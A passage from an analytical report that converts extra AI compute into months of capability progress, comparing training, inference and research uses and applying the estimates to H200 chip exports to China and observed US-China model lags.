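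AISI's time horizons for hacking tasks provide a separate check. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80 per cent horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If the horizon grows as a power of the token budget, ten times the tokens makes it about 4.5 times as long, or 2.2 doublings. AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so ten times the tokens is equivalent to about 10 months of progress.

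However, the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. If the doubling time is correspondingly shorter, about 3 months, the same gain amounts to only about 6 months. The 10-month figure compares the recipient with leaders who kept to small budgets, and the 6-month figure with leaders who also use large ones. Both figures rely on uncertain horizons. AISI normally limits its tests to 2.5 million tokens because the newest models otherwise succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon.

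None of these conversions works where the curve is flat. With ten times the compute, a recipient that already used the normal budget would gain about zero months on HealthBench but a substantial amount on FrontierMath. An analyst therefore needs to know the recipient's current budget as well as the compute multiple.

### Paying once or paying on every use

A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but pays for extra inference on every task. If it stops paying for the extra inference, the capability gain disappears.

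Whether it takes less compute to improve answers through more training or through more compute per answer depends on how many answers the model gives. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, generating one token takes roughly the square root of a model's training compute. For a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, this is 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per token, so the run uses as much compute as 10 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Increasing training compute 10x would use an extra 90 billion answers' worth. At Jones's rate, the developer could get the same improvement by using 15 times as much compute per answer, which adds 14 answers' worth of compute each time.

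Training becomes the more compute-efficient choice after about 6.4 billion answers. If 300 million people each asked one question a day, that would take about three weeks. The rule probably overstates the compute needed per token today, because developers increasingly train smaller models on more text so that they take less compute to run. Using less compute per token would raise the break-even number of answers, but a popular service would still reach it.

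The cost of reaching a fixed capability also falls quickly, as Epoch AI pointed out in its reply to Ord. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of running a model through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at a given score falls by a median of 73x a year, or by an average of 27x if one distorted score level is left out. At 27x a year, an answer that costs ten times the normal price today would cost the normal price in about eight months. By then the leaders would probably have better models, so cheaper inference lowers the price of the gain but doesn't increase the number of months it is worth.

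For someone with few tasks, using more inference takes far less extra compute than a larger training run. With the same assumptions, improving a million answers would take about 1/6,000 as much, and the recipient could start as soon as the chips were running. Villalobos and Atkinson point out that companies tend to offer the public versions that use little inference, so a few users can have a much more capable version of the same model. A small infusion that would add little to a national training programme could still let an agency or a company run a few thousand difficult tasks with more inference compute for each.

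## Dividing extra compute among training, use and experiments

The earlier estimates are for an infusion that goes entirely to one use, such as pretraining or longer reasoning. A real recipient divides its new chips among several uses, and the months it gains depend on both that division and how it divided its compute before.

### A simple model of the split

Ord's exchange rates, from the section on reinforcement learning, give pretraining a relative exponent of 1 and RL an exponent of 1/3. The simplest way to combine them is to add the two gains:

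capability = log<sub>10</sub>(P) + ⅓ × log<sub>10</sub>(R)

P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute. One unit of capability is the gain from ten times as much pretraining.

If a developer spends 95 per cent of its training compute on pretraining and 5 per cent on RL, and then doubles the total, the new compute adds more capability through RL than through pretraining. Putting it all into RL raises RL compute 21x, from 5 units to 105, and capability by 0.44. Putting it all into pretraining raises pretraining compute only 2.05x and capability by 0.31. If the developer starts from an even split, pretraining adds more. The new compute triples whichever stage receives it, which raises capability by 0.16 through RL or 0.48 through pretraining.

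RL does better in the first case only because it starts from a small base, as in the earlier R1-Zero example from DeepSeek. At a 95/5 split, the first extra chip adds about six times as much capability when used for RL as when used for pretraining. That advantage disappears once RL compute reaches a third of pretraining compute, which here takes only 27 per cent more total compute.

Training compute is best split so that an extra chip adds as much capability in pretraining as in RL. The gain from an extra chip is proportional to 1/P in pretraining and to 1/(3R) in RL, so the gains are equal when R is a third of P. RL then takes 25 per cent of training compute, whatever the size of the budget. With the other RL exponents considered earlier, 1/2 and 2/9, RL's best share would be 33 and 18 per cent respectively.

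The next table converts the gains into months, assuming that the leaders increase effective compute for both stages 15x a year. The figures are illustrative.

| Starting split (pretraining/RL) | Infusion | All to RL (months) | All to pretraining (months) | Best split (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 2x | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 95/5 | 4x | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| 95/5 | 10x | 5.8 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| 50/50 | 2x | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
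| 50/50 | 4x | 2.2 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 50/50 | 10x | 3.3 | 9.8 | 10.8 |

Even from a 95/5 start, RL is the better single use of the extra compute only for infusions below about 3.6x. The last column slightly exceeds the usual 6 and 10 months because it includes the gain from correcting a poor starting split. This correction adds about 1 month from 95/5 and 0.6 months from 50/50, and the developer could have made it without new chips.

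The exact split matters little in this model. With any RL share between 15 and 40 per cent, a recipient loses less than a quarter of a month compared with the best share. It loses much more by putting a large infusion entirely into one stage.

The same formula covers inference, with an exponent of 2/3. If the number of tasks is fixed, the best split gives half the compute to pretraining, a third to inference and a sixth to RL. A developer with a fast-growing service could not keep to this split, because every additional task needs more inference compute.

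### What chess models show about the two stages

Adding the gains assumes that RL brings the same return whether the base model (the model after pretraining) is strong or weak. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how pretraining and RL interact. Training large language models at many combinations of the two would cost too much, so they used chess, where a program can check every move.

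Researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that list several possible continuations before choosing one, so the models learned to reason in chess moves. Next they used reinforcement learning (RL) on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. The RL runs covered 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, with four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

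Shen and colleagues summarise the results in a joint law:

share solved = f(pretraining loss) + g × log<sub>10</sub>(RL compute ÷ 10<sup>20</sup>)

The share solved is the proportion of intermediate-difficulty puzzles a model solves in one attempt. The first term is the share it solves after 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP of RL, which depends on the model's pretraining loss. At that level of RL, ranking the models by pretraining loss or by puzzles solved gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99). The second term, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. In the fitted versions of the law, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

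The law is a straight line because most runs stopped before their gains levelled off. Shen and colleagues treat it as approximating the early part of the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues found. Only the 20-million-parameter models had enough RL for their gains to level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 per cent of puzzles solved, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings.

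When the researchers predicted each run from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. Leaving out every run of the largest size raised the error for that size to about 5 points, and this larger error is the best available guide to how the law performs on bigger models.

They then used the law to search for the best way to divide each compute budget. The best RL share rose from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter one. As in the simple model, a wide range of shares gave nearly the same result, but the whole range moved upwards as total compute grew.

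The simple model's 25 per cent lies inside this range, which is mildly reassuring, but the agreement is partly luck because the exponent of 1/3 comes from OpenAI's charts for a mathematics contest. The simple model also gives the same share at every budget, while the chess share rises with the budget. At the best split, the ratio of the two budgets equals the ratio of their exponents, so RL shares of 20 and 28 per cent correspond to relative exponents of 0.25 and 0.39.

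The best split also depends on how people will use the model. RL raised the share of puzzles solved in one attempt but did little for the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts, for which more pretraining was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, RL made models more likely to choose some correct moves they had almost never chosen, but also some wrong ones. A recipient that plans to run many attempts and check the answers therefore has more reason to put extra compute into pretraining.

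### Recipients with weak base models

RL on a weak base model starts from a lower level, improves more slowly and probably stops at a lower ceiling. If the exponents from chess held for language models, a 10x increase in RL compute alone would be worth about 2.0 months to a developer at the low end of the range and 2.9 months to one at the high end. Shen and colleagues also found that, on small budgets, cutting pretraining short to leave more compute for RL did not make up for the weaker starting point.

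Such a recipient would usually do better to enlarge its pretraining run first, unless it can download a stronger open model than it could train itself. In that case, it can spend the infusion on RL from the start, and its own record in pretraining matters much less.

The chess results are better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters, trained largely on mathematical text. They saved 14 versions with between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and gave each the same fine-tuning and then RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Again, versions with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL grew with pretraining. Because this experiment used only one model size, it cannot confirm the role of model size. It also does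 not establish the best share of compute for RL.

The best shares are much harder to apply to frontier models. The search covered budgets up to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, at most a ten-thousandth of a large frontier run. Extra data also reduced loss much faster in chess than in language, with an exponent of 0.68 compared with about 0.28 in the original Chinchilla fit. Pretraining and RL teach closely related skills in chess, whereas most of a language model's pretraining text has little to do with its RL problems.

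Shen and colleagues also count FLOP rather than chip time. RL leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so using a quarter of the FLOP for RL takes more than a quarter of the chip-hours.

### Experiments and the pace of software progress

Developers spend most of their R&D compute on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. Epoch AI combined press reports of total spending with its own calculations of what each model cost to train, and it left rehearsal runs out of the training figure.

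The same pattern probably continued in 2025. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI, although GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

Experiments improve the software multiplier, A, which raises the effective compute of every later training run. Whitfill and colleagues describe the process with an equation from the economics of growth:

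yearly gain in A ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software settles at λ/β times that rate. Here λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. Whitfill and colleagues estimate λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI, so software would eventually improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

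With a one-off infusion, software progress speeds up when the chips arrive, then slows as the easier improvements run out. An m-fold infusion eventually makes software better by a factor of m<sup>0.95</sup>, or 3.7x for a 4x infusion and 8.9x for a 10x infusion. This raises effective compute nearly as much as multiplying training compute by m would, but the gain arrives gradually.

However, the exponent of 0.95 applies to all research input, including people. When Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the model, labour accounts for about two-thirds of the input and compute for one-third. If the recipient gets more chips but no more researchers, the exponent falls to about 0.31. A 4x infusion then improves software by 1.5x in the long run, and a 10x infusion by 2.1x.

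The starting split also matters. If a developer uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs, putting 30 per cent more compute into those runs would quadruple their compute, which is worth about 6 months. If the same chips went to experiments, research compute would rise by only a third, which is worth at most 1.2 months.

By this arithmetic, OpenAI used far too much compute for experiments in 2024. With exponents of 1 and 0.95, it would have divided its R&D compute almost evenly. But the arithmetic probably leaves out several benefits of research, such as making finished models cheaper to run and ensuring that a much larger training run will work. Some of the compute outside final training runs also went to data and other work that feeds into released models. The exponents may also be wrong.

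Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts treat training and experiment compute as a single quantity. This simplification is accurate if the two grow at the same rate, or if the developer divides its compute in proportion to their returns. A 10/90 split is far from proportional to returns, and OpenAI's spending on the two probably grew at different rates in 2025.

### Whether chips can replace researchers

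The estimates of 0.95 and 0.31 differ only in what happens to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, a developer with few researchers can make up for them with more compute, but if it is near zero, compute and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions. Whitfill and colleagues' shares of one-third and two-thirds assume a σ of 1, which lies between these cases.

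*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from AI developers' spending on compute and staff, and gets opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, since developers bought far more compute per researcher as chips became cheaper. The alternative model accounts for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as frontier models grow. In this model, each large experiment became more expensive, yet developers did not replace compute with staff, so σ is about zero. The paper warns that its data on research compute and wages are limited.

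Most of this debate concerns whether a huge workforce of AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a standard formula:

research input = (½ × compute<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × labour<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

When ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can add. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30x. Both inputs enter the formula in the same way, so unlimited chips with the same researchers would also speed it up only about 30x.

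The table applies the formula to the standard cases to show how much more research a developer can do after an infusion, with extra chips and the same staff. Research input before the infusion is set to 1.

| Relationship between chips and researchers | After 4x compute | After 10x compute |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| σ = 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| ρ = −0.2 (σ about 0.83) | 1.9 | 2.8 |
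| Fixed proportions, already in balance | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first three rows are close together at 4x, so most of the dispute hardly matters for an infusion of that size, though it matters a good deal at 10x. In the extreme case of fixed proportions, the extra chips add nothing until the developer hires more people.

Since the early 2010s, research compute has grown far more than the number of researchers, and developers still want more of it. This is evidence against strong complementarity between the two, at least if compute means the total number of operations. Defenders of strong complementarity can reply that the relevant input is the number of experiments near frontier scale, which has grown much less. On that view, an infusion that multiplies both the final run and the experimental budget by ten does not speed up research. Each frontier-scale experiment also takes ten times as much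 compute, so the developer can run no more of them than before.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), conclude that the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise. The 0.95 figure and the two-thirds share for labour also come from them. Models published since then have not settled how a developer should divide its compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the division among them to future research.

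AI agents could make the dispute less important for recipients of chips. If agents can do the researchers' work, inference compute supplies labour, and an infusion can increase both inputs at once. The exponent would then move from 0.31 towards 0.95, by an amount that depends on how much of the work agents can do. That share may change suddenly if automated research has the kind of threshold described earlier.

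### A one-off gain compared with a faster pace

A larger training run gives a recipient a one-time gain, while faster research adds to its lead every month that the higher pace lasts. Gan (2026) gives a simple model of a lasting increase in pace in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on how long rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause frontier AI. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the pace of progress at any given capability rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research, so quadrupling that compute doubles the pace. Gan assumes the square root rather than estimating it from data. Capability research here includes training, so the doubling applies to all progress, not only to software.

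The table compares this with the other possibilities, for a recipient that would otherwise advance at the frontier's pace of 15x a year. Each row shows how many months ahead the recipient would be with 4 or 10 times the compute for that use. Whitfill and colleagues report only the ratio of λ to β, so the last two rows use Gan's square root for λ. Those rows also use a baseline software improvement of 3x a year.

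| What the infusion does | 4x, after 12 months | 4x, after 24 months | 10x, after 12 months | 10x, after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarges training runs once | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Speeds up all progress for good | 12 | 24 | 26 | 52 |
| Speeds up software progress for good | 4.9 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 21 |
| Speeds up software for a time, with more researchers | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Speeds up software for a time, with the same researchers | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

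With a 4x infusion, a lasting speed-up in software alone overtakes the training gain after about 15 months, while a temporary speed-up never does. The choice between training and research therefore depends mostly on whether improvements get harder to find, and it is more cautious to assume that they do. An analyst who reports 24 months for a 4x infusion is assuming that improvements do not get harder to find and that research compute drives all progress.

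A recipient that is behind the leader gains less from its own research because it can copy the leader's methods. Epoch AI says a rival could match the leaders' results far more cheaply once it knows which of their methods worked. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If a 4x infusion doubled the pace of the follower's own research, its total progress would therefore speed up by only about 19 per cent at first.

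The effect grows as the follower closes the gap and has less left to copy. If the leader stopped, Gan's follower would catch up in 12 months, with its own research running at 0.13 of the leader's pace. A 4x increase in research compute would raise that pace to 0.26, and a 10x increase would raise it to 0.41. Gan's closest cases, with paces of 0.27 and 0.42, have catch-up times of 9.1 and 7.6 months. In those cases the follower also copies less, so a follower that received the chips and kept copying at the same rate would catch up sooner.

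## How the estimates compare with chip-sale figures and observed gaps

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China is a real infusion to which these assumptions can be applied. The formula that converts an infusion into months can also convert the American lead in chips into a predicted lead in models, for comparison with analysts' estimates of the actual lead.

### How many chips the rule allowed and how many arrived

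Under the US rule of January 2026, chip exports to China cannot exceed half the quantity sold to American customers. Those customers bought a little under two million H200s and comparable AMD chips in 2025, and IAPS put the resulting limit at about 890,000. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), gives a range of 787,000 to one million. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, well above either estimate of the limit.

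Far fewer chips arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this total covers every licensed Hopper product, not just the H200.

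If all of the revenue came from H200s at the $27,000 a chip that IFP reports, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them. That fits CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which says several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000. Washington had approved ten buyers, so the total would be 100,000 if each obtained 10,000.

In November, about 600,000 more chips were in Hong Kong, and Beijing had not yet let them into mainland China. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. It did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

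The table converts these quantities into months at the standard frontier rate of 15x a year. The two baselines, described earlier, are the roughly 360,000 chips that the IAPS figures imply for 2026 and ChinaTalk's April estimate of the national stock, 2.8 million H100-equivalents. All the figures in months are illustrative calculations.

| Quantity of H200s | IAPS baseline: multiple | Months | National stock: multiple | Months |
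|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89,000 (sold in the quarter to October) | 1.25x | 1.0 | 1.03x | 0.1 |
| 200,000 (reported upper limit on Beijing's approvals) | 1.6x | 2.0 | 1.07x | 0.3 |
| 600,000 (held in Hong Kong) | 2.7x | 4.4 | 1.2x | 0.9 |
| 890,000 (allowed by the US rule) | 3.5x | 5.6 | 1.3x | 1.2 |

Measured against the national stock, the chips that Nvidia sold in that quarter are worth about four days of frontier progress.

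The size of the stock is uncertain. ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million would make the full 890,000 a multiple of 1.2x to 1.5x. The stock has also grown. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November, estimates that China rents the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad and that rented chips make up roughly a fifth of its supply. These figures imply a total of about 6 million, which would make the full 890,000 a multiple of 1.15x, worth a little over half a month.

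Chinese chips may also deliver less than their rated performance. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters. Domestic chips made up about 900,000 of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April. Counting the domestic chips at half their rating only raises the multiple for the full export volume from 1.32x to 1.38x, so this correction matters much less than the choice of baseline.

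### Who receives the chips and what they do with them

A national multiple describes an average recipient, so a single developer's multiple can differ. For a hypothetical developer with 50,000 H100-equivalents, 10,000 H200s would bring compute to 1.2x its current level, a gain of less than a month. Its full licence of 100,000 would bring it to 3x, a gain of about 5 months. According to IAPS, 280,000 H200s, under a third of the permitted total, would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026.

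Beijing's import policy encourages this kind of concentration. CNA cites a July report in The Information that officials would let companies buy limited quantities of H200s for training, while steering them towards Chinese processors for inference. Suppose China's final training runs use a tenth of its 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Adding 200,000 H200s to those runs alone would multiply their compute by 1.7 and be worth about 2.4 months. The same chips would be worth 0.3 months if they were spread evenly over all uses. The one-tenth share comes from OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024, and China's true share could easily be smaller, which would make the 2.4-month figure larger.

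### Whether imports add to domestic chips or replace them

All of these multiples assume that each imported chip adds to China's supply rather than replacing a domestic one. IFP argues in both its papers that this would be the case, because manufacturing capacity limits how many AI chips China can make. In December 2025 it expected China's output to reach only 1 to 2 per cent of US production in 2026, well short of what Chinese companies wanted to buy. It also expected Beijing to use purchasing rules to sustain demand for domestic chips, whatever the United States exported.

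Prices support the claim that chips were scarce. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Buyers would not pay that much if they could easily switch to domestic chips.

IFP's forecast was less accurate about Beijing. In its December paper, IFP noted that China had placed no restrictions on the H200 and expected Chinese companies to buy in volume. Beijing then withheld approval for large imports, which protects Huawei's market. The imports that do get through probably add to China's total compute, since the policy assigns them to training and leaves inference to domestic chips.

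Imports might still replace chips that Chinese firms would have smuggled or rented. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented pool. US officials returned the applications without action. A firm that could import H200s freely would have less reason to build abroad, so counting both its imports and its planned overseas chips would overstate the infusion.

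### The same sale under each assumption

The next table applies the assumptions from earlier sections to the full permitted volume, using a multiple of 1.3x for the national stock and 3.5x for the IAPS baseline. The figures for falling returns use a mildly bending curve, with the frontier's time horizon doubling every 207 days. The threshold row assumes that one important ability, worth 20 months of average progress, appears at an unknown point within the next two orders of magnitude. The last two rows apply Ord's exchange rates and assume that compute for the named use rises by the full multiple.

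| Assumption | 1.3x (months) | 3.5x (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady returns, all compute to pretraining | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Falling returns, recipient early on the curve | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Falling returns, recipient with 100 times as much compute | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| One threshold | 6% chance of 20, otherwise 0 | 27% chance of 20, otherwise 0 |
| All compute to inference | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| All compute to RL | 0.4 | 1.9 |

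Among the assumptions about capability, how the chips are used affects the estimate most. Using them for pretraining gives three times as many months as using them for RL, while the curvature changes the result by a factor of at most 1.7. The threshold does not change the average.

Within the usual range of estimates, the rate of frontier progress matters less than how the chips are used. A 3.5x infusion is worth 6.5 months if software progress is 2x a year and 4.4 months if it is 6x. The extreme estimates of software progress, 1.12x and 60x a year, give 8.7 and 2.6 months, about the same spread as between using the chips for pretraining and using them for RL.

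Both are small beside the uncertainty about the multiple. The same 890,000 chips are worth 0.6 months when added to a base of 6 million H100-equivalents, but about 7 months when treated as a 5x multiple of one year's new supply, a twelvefold difference. The gap between what the rule allowed and what Nvidia sold adds another factor of about ten. Finding out who received the chips, and what those companies already had, would therefore improve the estimate more than refining the exponent.

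### What happens to the American side

Exports can also reduce the compute that American developers receive. Nvidia's H200s use some of the same memory, factory capacity and packaging as its newer Blackwell chips. IFP estimates that, if memory supply is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s. American buyers would then lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained.

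This applies to newly made chips. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling H200s from Nvidia's existing stock would deprive American buyers, who had mostly moved to Blackwell. Of the roughly 950,000 H200s Nvidia had available in March 2026, about 700,000 came from that stock and 250,000 from new production.

In a December paper, IFP estimates that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The range depends on number formats. Blackwell chips can calculate with four-bit numbers, which makes them much faster but less exact, while Hopper chips need at least eight bits. The advantage is 21x at eight bits, which IFP considers the better comparison for training because developers were not yet known to train large models with four-bit calculations.

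If China's own production in 2026 is one unit and the American total is 21, exporting four units to China cuts the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 21x to 4.2x, assuming the exports displace no Blackwells. The four units follow IFP's estimate that one million H200s would be four times China's output. If a quarter of the exported chips are new and displace Blackwells at IFP's rate, the ratio falls to 3.9x, and if all of them are new, it falls to 2.8x. At the standard frontier rate, the predicted American lead in these three cases would be 6.4, 6.0 and 4.6 months. Diversion therefore matters much more for sustained production than for clearing old stock, where it has little effect.

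In IFP's scenarios with no limit on quantity, the American advantage ranges from 6.7x down to about 1.3x, depending on Chinese demand and the use of four-bit calculation. A 1.3x advantage would mean a lead of about a month, but that scenario assumes a policy much looser than the January rule.

### Predicted and observed lags

The ratio without exports gives a testable prediction of how far a follower trails the leaders. If the follower has 1/21 of the leaders' effective compute and uses equally good methods, it trails them by the time they took to grow their effective compute 21-fold. At growth of 15x a year, that is 13.5 months, and a ratio of 49x gives 17.2 months.

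Observed lags are much shorter. Epoch AI put open-weight models, which anyone can download, about 4 months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are a rough guide to the Chinese lag. They are consistent with Chan's description of the best Chinese models as "several months or more" behind.

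At the standard rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to an effective compute gap of only 2.5x to 4.9x. Any explanation, or combination of explanations, has to account for a factor of 4 to 20.

Part of the mismatch arises because IFP's ratio is a forecast for chips produced during 2026, while developers had mostly used older chips to train the models they released by May or July of that year. IFP also calculated the ratio for a scenario without smuggling, whereas ChinaTalk's median estimate is that 140,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025. A long predicted lag could still be right for later models.

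### Total stock instead of a year's production

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That 7.2x ratio is a third of IFP's lower figure, largely because China bought many American chips before the controls tightened.

China's 10 per cent share excludes most of the chips that its companies rent abroad. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* quotes Institute for Progress figures that put rented compute at 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and possibly 32 per cent by 2027. Including rented compute at the 2026 level raises China's share to about 13 per cent, close to the eighth of world compute that ChinaTalk estimated in April, and brings the ratio to 5.5x.

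The table shows the predicted lag for each ratio at three rates of growth in the frontier's effective compute. The 15x column is the standard case, the 30x column assumes software progress of 6x a year, and the 100x column uses the growth implied by a four-month doubling of the time horizon.

| Measure of the compute gap | US-to-China ratio | Lag at 15x a year (months) | Lag at 30x a year (months) | Lag at 100x a year (months) |
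|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced in 2026, four-bit | 49x | 17.2 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Chips produced in 2026, eight-bit | 21x | 13.5 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| All chips since 2022 | 7.2x | 8.7 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| All chips since 2022, with Chinese rentals | 5.5x | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Using the accumulated chip stock instead of a year's production cuts the lower prediction by about 5 months and the higher one by 8 or 9. Accounting for rentals cuts about one more month. This leaves a predicted gap of 7.6 months at the standard rate, compared with an observed gap of 4 to 7 months.

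There is also evidence that Chinese developers train on chips they cannot legally import. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that they were trained on Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk, which attributes an analysis of this kind to the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, counts six such models from four laboratories and notes that the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled the chips. A prediction based on domestic chip production alone is therefore untenable, but the patterns do not show how much Blackwell compute each run used.

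### National stocks and single training runs

Even the accumulated stock is only a proxy for the compute behind each side's best model. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. IFP's March paper reports that running models is expected to take up to two-thirds of all compute in 2026. Only part of an American advantage in chips may therefore go into a larger training run, with the rest serving more users and cloud customers and supplying more rival laboratories.

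A modest difference in concentration would close the remaining gap. If the leading Chinese developer put twice as large a share of its country's compute into its best model as the leading American developer did, the 5.5x ratio would become 2.8x and the predicted lag about 4.5 months. But compute could instead be less concentrated in China. ChinaTalk equates all of China's rented frontier compute with roughly what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025, and several Chinese companies have to share it.

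Only figures for individual companies could settle this, and developers rarely publish them.

### Learning from the leaders

Followers can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's output or steal its weights, and ChinaTalk lists all three as reasons to expect a narrower gap in model capability than in compute. After the corrections for stock and rentals, copying would only need to make each Chinese chip 1.1 to 2.3 times as productive as an American one to account for the observed lags. MIRI's estimates of catch-up progress are much larger, at 16x to 60x a year.

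It is too small to detect in the data. A faster frontier would produce the same result. If the frontier advances 100x a year, the stock ratio predicts a lag of about 5 months without any copying. The time horizons measured since 2024 give some reason to believe the faster rate, and ChinaTalk's argument gives good reason to believe in copying, but a single lag figure isn't enough to determine how much each contributes.

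Copying would matter more if concentration favoured the Americans. If the compute gap between the best single runs is 20x, followers would need to get four to eight times as much out of each chip.

### Diminishing returns and flattering tests

Diminishing returns alone are a weak explanation for short lags. Because of the cancellation described earlier, a flattening curve that leaders and followers share does not change the lag in months. The lag shrinks only when the leaders' progress comes from software that improves models regardless of their compute, and followers obtain that software at once. In that case, with the return to compute at a quarter of its standard value, a 21x gap would mean a lag of about 6 months instead of 13. This explanation also depends on copying, so short lags are not independent evidence in the dispute over whether pretraining has stopped yielding worthwhile gains.

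Tests could make the lag look shorter than it is. Followers may train towards well-known benchmarks, and a leader that already scores near the maximum has little room to show its lead. Public comparisons also leave out models that American laboratories use internally before release. If these problems hid half of the true lag, the true lag would be 8 to 14 months, and the standard prediction of 7.6 months would be too short instead of too long.

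The AI Security Institute's range extends to longer lags than Epoch AI's single figure, as we would expect if cyber tasks are harder to prepare for than general benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because the two estimates come from different months and cover different skills, and a lag of 4 months is consistent with both. Testing the same Chinese and American models on both public and unpublished questions would be far more informative, since preparation could raise only the public scores.

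### What would separate the explanations

Changes in the lag over the next year or two should help show why it is short. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubles in a year, with 75 per cent of the new chips going to the United States and 1/21 as many going to China. The accumulated ratio would rise from 7.2x to 10.8x, and the predicted lag from 8.7 to 10.6 months. The actual lag should lengthen by about two months if it is short now because China still benefits from chips it acquired earlier, but it should hardly change if it is short because followers copy quickly. Two months is less than the width of the institute's range, so one year might not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

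The American rule on rented compute, which took effect on 19 November 2026, could cause a larger shock. Data centres abroad now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide about a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. Losing all of it would cut that compute by a third, a loss equal to 1.8 months of progress at the standard frontier rate.

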